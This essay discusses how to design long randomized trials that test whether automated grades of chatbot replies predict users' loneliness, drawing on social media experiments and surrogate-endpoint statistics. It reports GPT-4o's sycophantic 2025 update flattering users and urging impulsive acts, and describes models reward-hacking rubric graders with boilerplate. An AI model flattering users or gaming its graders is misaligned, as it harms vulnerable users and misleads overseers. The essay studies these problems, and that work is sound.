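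No company appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned a live chatbot's ordinary users to different response policies and measured their loneliness or wellbeing. Guingrich and Graziano randomized whether people used Replika, not how it replied. Kirk and colleagues varied the replies, but in a chatbot they set up for their trial. Companies may have run such experiments and kept the results private.

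### How a live trial would work

Suppose a company wants to test a policy that encourages lonely users to spend time with other people, as OpenAI's sample reply does. It should randomize by user, not by conversation. If someone got the new policy on Monday and the old one on Tuesday, a survey six months later couldn't show which policy had affected them.

The next difficulty is keeping the two policies distinct for months while the company releases new models. One common design is a long-term holdout, a small random group that stays on the old version while everyone else gets the new ones. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the product outside the holdout often keeps changing, so the comparison measures the combined effect of many changes. If the newer model also gave better recipes and wrote better code, nobody could tell how much its emotional reliance grade had mattered. The company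 could avoid this by applying both policies to each new model it releases. It should also grade some replies from each group every month to check that the two groups' replies still differ.

Early results can be the opposite of later ones. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality controls, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

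Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the company would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months. This is less reassuring for chatbots, because a response grade and a loneliness score have much less in common than two measurements of how much people watch. The experts also listed changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are more common, and a new response policy is arguably such a change.

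At the end of the trial, both groups should be surveyed about their loneliness and contact with other people, including users who have stopped using the chatbot. An outside organisation should run the survey because some users may not want to tell a company that its product has made them lonely.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI already compares models on live users, but with measures much quicker to collect than wellbeing. Before a release, it runs an A/B test, a randomized comparison on a small number of users, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o did well in these tests, but OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after starting the release.

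OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, a model gets rewards for replies that score well. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

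OpenAI's tests on prepared conversations also generally looked good, but some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It released the model despite the testers' concerns because the test results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

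The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The thumbs-up rating failed as a guide because people tend to like being agreed with, as Cheng and colleagues found in experiments. But OpenAI didn't measure anyone's wellbeing, and it withdrew the model because of how it behaved. Two quick signals, users' ratings and expert testers' impressions, conflicted, and OpenAI came to think the testers were right. That is a reason to prefer expert judgement to user ratings, but it isn't evidence that expert judgement predicts loneliness.

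A few days earlier, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This may not solve the problem, because the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial still appealed to people after three weeks, even though it left them less satisfied with their social lives.

### What the social media experiments found

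Researchers have measured wellbeing in large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, but they randomized whether people used the platform, not how it behaved. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much they would want to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks. The 61% who would accept less than $102 were randomly assigned either to be paid to leave or to keep using it as usual. More than 90% of those paid to leave did so, and fewer than 2% of participants missed the final survey.

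Leaving Facebook improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD. It freed about an hour a day, and people said they spent more time with friends and family but also watched more television alone. The correlation between Facebook use and wellbeing in the same data implied a much larger effect than the experiment found. The observational studies of chatbot users rely on similar correlations, so their results warrant caution.

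Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% of participants to leave for six weeks and the rest to leave for one. Leaving Facebook for longer improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram for longer improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. The average improvement across the two platforms was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

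Some of the 2020 participants also let researchers track which apps they used. People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. In 2018, when researchers relied on self-reports, the shift to offline life had looked larger. People who leave a chatbot may likewise move to another app.

If giving up Facebook or Instagram for weeks improves people's mood by less than a tenth of an SD, and giving up AI assistants for two weeks lowers loneliness by about 0.10 SD, changing some of a chatbot's replies will probably have a far smaller effect on the average user.

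### Consent and access to the data

Facebook has also changed what people saw without asking them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on 689,003 users over one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group's news feeds and some posts containing negative words from another's. Each group had its own comparison group, from which Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

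The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts showed the opposite pattern. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 SD, and Facebook could detect them only because the experiment was so large. The study also measured what people typed, which may differ from how they felt.

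The study became notorious for how it handled consent. Its researchers counted each user's acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, decided that its ethics rules did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research. Verma stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of getting informed consent and letting participants opt out.

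A chatbot trial would need more care than this, because it would involve private conversations and some of its participants would be vulnerable. The 2020 election study is a better model. Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds, told those who clicked about the study, and enrolled only those who agreed. The survey organisation NORC conducted the surveys. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text. Meta could not block any result.

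The 2012 experiment did have one feature worth copying. Software counted the words, and no researcher read the posts. An automated grader could likewise score a participant's conversations and give researchers only the scores.

Asking for consent greatly shrinks the sample. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 673,388 clicked, 43,249 agreed and enrolled, and 19,857 were in the main analysis. The participants were more liberal and more politically engaged than Facebook users in general. A chatbot trial should lose fewer people because nobody would have to give anything up, but the users most attached to the chatbot could be unusually keen or unusually reluctant to answer questions about it.

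People who know exactly what a trial is testing may also change their answers. The 2018 recruitment advertisement mentioned only a study of "internet browsing". A chatbot company could tell people that it was comparing reply styles and would ask how they were doing, without telling them which style they had.

The company would also have to decide which replies to leave out of the experiment. Nobody should get worse replies about suicide for the sake of a comparison, so both groups should get the company's best crisis response. For ordinary loneliness, where nobody knows which policy leaves people better off, it's easier to justify giving some users the old policy. An outside board could check the results during the trial and stop it if one group was doing badly, as the safety board did in CAST.

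### Why the company must identify attached users first

Emotional reliance policies are meant to help a small share of users. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. Suppose a new policy lowers loneliness by 0.2 SD among those users and does nothing for anyone else. The average effect across all users is then 0.0015 × 0.2 = 0.0003 SD.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d SD, a simple trial needs about 15.7/d² people in each group, or about 174 million per group for an effect of 0.0003 SD. If people clicked on invitations as often as Facebook users did in 2020, the company would have to invite about 5.5 billion people, even if everyone who clicked went on to answer.

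If the trial includes only attached users, the effect is 0.2 SD and each group needs about 390 people. The other 99.85% of users don't benefit, so including them only adds noise to the comparison.

The company has to flag attached users before it assigns them to a policy, because the policy can change who gets flagged. Suppose each group has 1,000 attached users, half of them 0.5 SD lonelier than average and half 1 SD lonelier. Under the new policy, the less lonely half stop telling the chatbot how much it means to them, but nobody's loneliness changes. If the company flags users after six months, it finds all 1,000 in the old group, who average 0.75 SD lonelier, but only the 500 loneliest in the new group, who average 1 SD lonelier. The new policy would then seem to have raised loneliness by 0.25 SD.

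If the company flags people from their conversations in the month before the trial, when everyone still has the old policy, the two groups will differ only by chance. The company also has to decide in advance whom it is studying. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that subgroup analyses can produce unreliable findings if researchers don't design the study for them.

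Flagging is imperfect, and even a low error rate matters. If an automated classifier catches 90% of attached users but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, only about 12% of the people it flags will be attached, because attachment is so rare. The table shows how this and other complications change the numbers, again assuming that the policy helps only attached users.

| Who is in the trial | Benefit to attached users | Average effect | People needed per group |
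|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.2 SD | 0.0003 SD | 174 million |
| Flagged users, all of them attached | 0.2 SD | 0.2 SD | 390 |
| Flagged users, half of them attached | 0.2 SD | 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| Flagged users, 12% of them attached | 0.2 SD | 0.024 SD | 28,000 |
| Flagged users, all of them attached | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 6,300 |

The last row may assume the most realistic benefit, since 0.2 SD is twice what typical ChatGPT users gained by giving up AI assistants altogether. Attached users could gain more, but nobody has shown that they do. Adjusting for starting loneliness would reduce all of these numbers, roughly by half if scores months apart correlate at about 0.73, as they did over a year on the UCLA scale.

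The company could confirm its flags with a short questionnaire on dependence before assigning anyone. A message saying that someone seems too attached to a chatbot could upset them and influence their answers. To avoid this, the company could send the same neutral invitation to flagged users and a larger number of others, so that receiving one wouldn't reveal whether a user had been flagged.

A company would need roughly 8 million weekly users to find about 780 attached people who will answer a survey, if 6% of those invited took part. If only one in 530 took part, as in the Facebook study, it would need nearly 280 million. OpenAI said in its first account of the sycophancy episode that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so ChatGPT could recruit enough people even at the lower rate, but most of its competitors could not.

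A trial of people who are already attached can't show whether a policy prevents attachment, which could well be its main benefit. To test prevention, the company would have to recruit people at higher risk of attachment, such as new users who have few friends. This group is larger, but the policy would probably help its members less on average.

### Forecasting the long term from early measures

Companies would like to forecast results instead of waiting six months for each one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by combining several early measures.

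The method combines an experiment with observational data on other people. The experiment records each person's treatment and early results, but not the long-term outcome. The observational data includes both the same early measures and the long-term outcome. The researcher uses the observational data to learn how the early measures predict the outcome, then applies that prediction to everyone in the experiment. The predicted value is the surrogate index, and the difference between its averages in the experiment's two groups is the forecast effect of the treatment.

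Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme that ran in four places in California. They hid the long-term results for one of them, Riverside, and used data from the other three to learn how employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters predicted later employment. The forecast for Riverside was close to the programme's measured effect over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the measured effect.

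The forecast is right only if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing that affects people's results also affected which treatment they got, after allowing for what the researcher knows about them. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures. This is Prentice's fourth condition, applied to a group of measures at once.
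- Comparability: people with the same early measures and background have the same long-term outcomes, on average, in both sets of data.

Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because each can capture a path from treatment to outcome that the others miss. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on online advertisements may predict sales well when the advertisements are informative, but a company that then tries clickbait will get many clicks and few sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website makes the forecast less likely to overstate sales from clickbait.

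The invented example of a surrogate paradox works the same way. An index based on the grade alone forecasts that loneliness will fall by 0.05 SD, while one that also includes the eight extra minutes of daily use correctly forecasts a rise of 0.03 SD.

But the company would have to estimate the effect of an extra minute from observational data. Suppose each minute really raises loneliness by 0.004 SD, not 0.01 SD, and the rest of the association comes from lonely people choosing to chat more. The policy then lowers loneliness by 0.018 SD, and the index wrongly forecasts harm. Such errors happen in practice. A 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, showed that several observational methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and that some got its direction wrong.

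Athey and colleagues also show that the two datasets the method requires are not enough to test surrogacy and comparability. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that attempts to relax these assumptions have so far replaced them with others.

A further difficulty is that a response policy continues after the early measurements end. If a company measures grades and minutes after two weeks and forecasts loneliness at six months, the policy keeps shaping conversations for the five and a half months in between. Someone's use might level off or keep climbing, and two weeks of data may not show which. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent product change breaks the usual surrogacy assumption for this reason.

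They also report broad agreement that an index works well only for experiments like those used to build it. An index built from changes to notifications could be badly wrong about changes to how a feed ranks posts. A company can also make a good predictor less reliable by optimizing for it. If people who return after seven days tend to stay for months, the company may start notifying everyone on the seventh day, and return visits will no longer predict much about who stays. Training a model on its own response grade could likewise make the grade a worse predictor of users' wellbeing.

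The workshop's experts found it hard to beat a much simpler forecast, the early value of the outcome itself. For a chatbot company, that would mean asking users about loneliness and contact with friends after four weeks, instead of trying to infer them from grades and minutes of use. Loneliness scores change slowly, so the four-week answers might miss a real effect, but they at least measure the outcome directly.

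*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that, for Netflix, running more short experiments is probably more useful than waiting for reliable long-term results. Netflix could check this because it had long-term results to compare with its forecasts. Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that validating an index requires at least some long experiments, and that even a few are very informative. A chatbot company could start with a single trial that surveys the same flagged users after one month and after six months.

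## A trial programme that could validate a response grade

To validate a grade, researchers would need to test several response policies, because a trial of one policy gives only one point on the graph of loneliness against grade. Schultzberg (2026) proves that testing several is necessary in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a Spotify paper on automated scores for AI products. A score can meet Prentice's criteria in every experiment and still be useless for predicting which product changes will help.

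### What to fix before the trial

Researchers should write down the grade, the outcome, the population and the time span before they see any data. Twelve grading criteria and four questionnaires make 48 pairs, and two or three would look significant by chance. A chatbot trial could adapt medicine's checklist for such protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*.

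Fixing the grade means freezing the written standard, the version of the automated grader and the rule for combining a user's grades. The score on each criterion is still worth storing, because an average can hide which criteria are useful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, scored 60 sales conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service and parents seeking partners for their adult children. Making a sale correlated at 0.37 with the score for finding out what the parent needed, 0.35 with the score for pacing the conversation and 0.02 with the score for remembering details. Its correlation with the overall score was 0.27, lower than with either of the first two criteria. The study was small and measured sales rather than wellbeing, but a reliance standard could easily mix useful and useless criteria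 in the same way.

I would suggest a single primary outcome, such as the eight-item loneliness score at six months, with evenings spent with other people as a secondary measure. The trial would enrol adults whom the company has identified as attached before it assigns anyone to a policy. Six months is longer than most chatbot trials have followed people, but the extra time matters because short-term benefits may not last. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials of AI emotional support, which found short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks.

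If researchers stop a trial after a month and assume that the result will last, they are using loneliness at one month as another surrogate. The grade then has to predict loneliness at one month, which has to predict later loneliness. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that such a chain needs stricter assumptions than either link alone.

### The groups

The policies should differ widely in grade, and their warmth should vary independently of grade. If every warm policy also had a high grade, nobody could tell whether warmth or the graded quality had helped. The programme therefore needs some replies that are friendly but poor by the written standard, such as flattery, and others that are cool but meet the standard well, such as a brief, dry suggestion to ring a friend.

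One group keeps the current chatbot. Every other group is compared with it, so it should be larger than each of them. With six policies, a common rule is to make it about 2.4 times as large (the square root of six). A chance error in its average moves all six points up or down together, which does not change the correlation but can make every policy look better or worse than it is.

Another group uses no AI. It has no replies to grade, so it can't appear on the graph, but it shows whether even the best policy leaves people better off than having no chatbot. The ChatGPT trial paid people $40 a week to stop using it, which would come to $1,040 a person over six months. Losing the chatbot could also distress attached users. The most one can ask is probably for a small group of volunteers to stop for a month, then to compare them with the other groups at one month. Ibrahim and colleagues had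 a cheaper version, a group that only filled in the first and last surveys, but its members could still use their own chatbots.

In every group, the company records grades, minutes of use and contact with people. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) shows how to collect several kinds of rating in one trial. Participants rated the AI straight after the conversation and reported on their doctor's visit at day 14. Clinicians graded up to 102 conversations from each group without knowing which model had produced them.

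Human graders are needed because an automated one may favour a style. In Schultzberg's example, an automated grader recognises good replies 90% of the time under the old policy but 87% under the new one, perhaps because it is used to the old phrasing. A real improvement of 2 percentage points then appears as a fall of 0.25. Grading more replies makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error. Clinicians would have to grade a sample from each policy to reveal the difference in the grader's accuracy, which matters a good deal when some policies are warm and others cold.

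### Six invented policies

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is a difference from the group that kept the current chatbot. Grades are on a ten-point scale, and a negative loneliness figure means users became less lonely.

| Policy | Grade | Minutes a day | Loneliness if extra minutes are harmless (SD) | Loneliness if each extra minute adds 0.01 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, flatters the user | −2 | +6 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
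| Cold and curt | −1 | −12 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Current replies, lightly reworded | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Warm, asks about friends | +1 | +14 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Cold, suggests seeing people | +2 | −4 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Warm, helps plan time with people | +3 | +20 | −0.16 | +0.04 |

If extra minutes are harmless, the best-fitting line through the six points is:

change in loneliness = 0.002 − 0.051 × change in grade

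Each extra grade point is associated with a fall in loneliness of about 0.05 SD, and the trial-level R² is 0.94. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as expected, since a policy that doesn't change the grade shouldn't change loneliness. The surrogate threshold effect is about 1.7 points. If a seventh policy raised the grade by two points, the company could predict with reasonable confidence that it would reduce loneliness, but a policy that raised it by one point would still need its own trial. The threshold is more useful than the R² because, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes, nobody has settled how high an R² needs to be.

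If extra minutes displace other people, the same policies with the same grades give:

change in loneliness = 0.027 − 0.021 × change in grade

The R² is now 0.13, and no rise in the grade would be large enough to predict a benefit. The best-graded policy leaves users slightly lonelier than the current chatbot does, while the cold and curt policy, which has a poor grade, does them some good. Adding minutes of use to the regression brings the R² back to 0.95, which is encouraging, but two predictors can fit six points fairly easily.

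Six data points are few even for one predictor. Two unrelated measures would give an average R² of 0.20 across six policies, and only a value above about 0.66 would be statistically significant. A programme of this size could show that a grade is bad or provide early evidence for a good one, but certifying a grade would take many more comparisons. In Schultzberg's simulations, a company derived its release rule from past experiments and aimed to be wrong about at most 5% of the changes it released. The rule missed that target 20% of the time with 100 past experiments and 6% of the time with 400. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* mentions splitting a single large trial by country or month of recruitment, which would give more data points, but they would still come from the same six policies.

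Real data can look like the last column. Schultzberg took 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article, and had a language model score how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Both the scores and the clicks were measured fairly precisely, yet the R² was 0.02. The threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no headline could have qualified and all would have needed a live test. Clarity was perhaps never likely to predict clicks, and the kindness of a chatbot's reply may be no better at predicting how full a user's diary is.

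### What measurement error does

The table gives true effects, but a trial measures them with error, which lowers the measured R². According to Schultzberg, with many policies, the measured R² is the true R² multiplied by the reliabilities of the grade and the outcome. A reliability is the share of the measured spread between policies that is real. In the paper's example, a true R² of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 give a measured R² of 0.24.

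Suppose each policy has 400 users and the grades are exact. Chance then moves each group's average loneliness by about 0.05 SD. In the harmless-minutes column, the true effects have a spread of 0.10 SD, so the reliability is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²), or 0.8. The measured R² would be about 0.75, and the grade would still look good.

Those effects are probably too large, though. If they were all a fifth of the size, the reliability would drop to 0.14 and the measured R² to 0.13, the same as for the useless grade, so the company would reject a grade that worked. Getting the measured R² back to 0.75 would take 10,000 users per policy, or roughly half that after adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. Researchers can also subtract the known error from the measured spread, as Schultzberg does. This removes the bias on average but leaves a small trial as uncertain as before.

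Chance differences between groups can also make a grade look like a better surrogate than it is. If one group happens to contain more people who are coping well, it will tend to have both better grades and less loneliness, even if the policies are identical. The remedy is to split each group at random and take the grades from one half and the loneliness scores from the other. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, used such splits on an archive of 262 online experiments. The apparent payoff from choosing metrics in the usual way was 0.249 with the splits, but 0.562 when the same customers supplied both the early measure and the result it was supposed to predict.

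### When models train on the grade

Everything above concerns policies that people designed. But training a model to raise the grade rewards any change that raises it, including changes that do nothing for the user. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI both trains and tests models against its own guides.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from another company also graded the answers. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger grader's score peaked at 31% at about step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. Hiding a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them,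 reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

A better grader doesn't fix the problem if the written standard leaves things out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), leading models that graded against the standard preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions, while models of the same class that judged without it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the standards rewarded answers for including something, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can satisfy many safety criteria by adding boilerplate disclaimers.

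Something similar could happen with lonely users. If the standard rewards mentioning other people, training could produce a chatbot that ends every reply with a sentence about friends, and users would soon stop reading that sentence. Suppose training raised the grade by three points, but only one of those points came from changes that reduce loneliness. The line from the worked example would predict a fall in loneliness of 0.15 SD, but the real fall would be 0.05 SD.

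The programme can test for this directly. During training, the company saves copies of the model early, midway and late, and assigns users to each. If the early copy lies on the line and the late one lies well above it, the grade stopped predicting wellbeing somewhere in between, and the company knows roughly how hard it can train before that happens. An easier check is to keep a second grade out of training and compare it with the first. A widening gap between them is a reason to worry, but agreement doesn't prove safety, since both grades could miss the same problem.

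### New models, teenagers and other countries

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using language models as judges, notes, following measurement theory, that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted in a particular context, not of the test itself. A company that validates a grade on rewordings of one model's replies therefore can't assume the grade is also valid for its next model, or for a version with a new voice or a longer memory.

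Combining different kinds of change in one graph can be misleading. In Schultzberg's example, the score has no relation to the outcome within either of two kinds of change, but one kind tends to have both higher scores and better outcomes, so the pooled R² is 0.81. If newer models are better than older ones at everything, a graph that mixes model replacements with rewordings could easily produce a similar figure. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* describes methods from medical statistics that let the relationship differ between classes of treatment. A chatbot programme would have to run several policies in each class to use these methods.

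Teenagers need their own trial. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, as did Ibrahim and colleagues. In their paper on the lessons of social media, Li and colleagues cite a study in which the link between social media use and momentary wellbeing was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. If the effects of chatbot policies vary in the same way, the average effect of any policy could be close to zero. Researchers would also need parents' consent and a narrower range of policies, probably without the flattering one.

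The effect of culture is harder to predict. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that norms about social support differ and that their American results might change in size or direction elsewhere. Advising someone to talk to their mother about a divorce may help in one family and do serious harm in another, but a written standard that rewards this advice would give both replies the same grade. However, the effects they found weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties, so a result may carry over between groups of American adults better than one might fear.

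### Retesting

A company that starts releasing models on the grade alone stops collecting the data that would show whether the grade still works. To prevent this, Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of the changes that would have passed to a live trial anyway. For a chatbot company, this could mean that one release in five, chosen at random, has a comparison group and a loneliness survey at six months. The choice has to be random because a company choosing for itself would tend to pick the releases it felt sure about.

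A company should always run a new trial when it releases a new generation of model, adds a feature such as voice, changes the grader, or starts training on a grade it had used only for testing. This trial can be smaller than the original programme. It checks whether the new policy's result falls within the range predicted by the line fitted in the original programme. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise chatbots for wellbeing, also recommends opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation and rerunning the same test scenarios after each update.

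### Cost, worse replies and models that disappear

With 5,000 users for each of six policies and 12,000 on the current one, the programme needs 42,000 people. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, seven ten-minute surveys would cost £14 a person, or about £590,000 in all. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford this, though it is a lot for a university. Recruitment would be harder. ChatGPT has an estimated 1.2 million attached users a week, so about one in 29 of them would have to take part, and few other companies have enough users to run the programme.

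The ethical objection is that some users would get replies that the company's own clinicians consider worse. I don't find this very strong for most of the policies, since nobody knows whether those replies are worse for users. A low-graded policy can also be an earlier version of the product, which millions of people were using a year before. Flattery is different, because two sets of experiments have already linked it to harm in people's relationships. An ethics board might allow a flattering policy only in a mild form, or not at all, and the programme would lose a useful point on the graph.

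Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly debriefs, advice on relationships with AI at the end, and a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants pressed the button only for technical faults. That is reassuring about ordinary adults in five-to-ten-minute sessions, but it may not hold for attached users over six months, so an outside board would need authority to stop one policy without ending the whole trial.

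Models will also be replaced before the results arrive. The company can carry each policy over to the new model, and the programme is testing the grade, which may stay in use through several models. If participants let researchers keep their transcripts, anyone who later writes a better standard can regrade the old conversations and check whether the new grades would have predicted the outcomes, without recruiting more users. But with only six policies, someone who tries 50 standards will find one that fits by luck, so a standard that does well on old transcripts still needs a new trial.

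### Cheaper designs

An outside group could do part of this without any company's cooperation by steering an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and alter). A steering vector can be set to any strength, so each user could get a slightly different dose, which yields a whole curve instead of a few points. But all those doses vary the same quality, so to separate warmth from the grade, researchers would need at least a second vector, such as one that makes the model more likely to encourage contact with other people. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors before choosing one, which also changed how much the model flattered people.

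An encouragement design suits companies that won't assign replies. Major chatbots already let users choose a warmer or more businesslike tone, so the company can suggest the businesslike setting to a random half of users, who are free to ignore it. Suppose 30% of that half use the setting, compared with 10% of the others, and average loneliness is 0.01 SD lower in the half that got the suggestion. Dividing 0.01 by the 20-point difference in uptake gives a fall of 0.05 SD among people who switched because of the suggestion. Because the effect is diluted to a fifth, detecting it takes 25 times as many people. The estimate also assumes that the suggestion affected loneliness only by changing which setting people used, which is doubtful if it made some users wonder whether they had become too fond of a chatbot.

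Linking graded conversations to repeated surveys is the cheapest option, but it provides only individual-level evidence. It may be most useful for choosing which criteria to include in the trial.

### A floor for plainly bad replies

Grades can be useful before any of this work is done. We don't need a six-month trial to judge that a reply is bad if it praises someone for going days without speaking to anybody, and a company can reasonably refuse to release a model that often gives such replies. A grade used for this purpose only needs to separate awful replies from acceptable ones, which is much easier than predicting loneliness. The therapy study in which the least competent tenth of therapists had the worst outcomes gives some hope that grades can make that separation.

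Chen and colleagues tested the matchmaking service this way, keeping safety as a separate layer from the quality scores and sales figures. For emotional reliance, a safety floor should contain only criteria on which nearly all clinicians agree. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time across its whole standard, so much of that standard wouldn't qualify. Mistakes on the disputed parts, such as whether to end with a question, could also hurt isolated users who get real comfort from the chatbot.

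The risk is that a minimum grade will be used to rank models. When almost every model passes, the remaining differences between 97% and 99% look like progress, and companies will claim that users are better off. Accelerated approval offers a workable rule. A company may block a model that falls below the minimum without running a trial, but before it tells the public that a higher grade is good for lonely people, it should have enrolled users in a trial that could disprove the claim.
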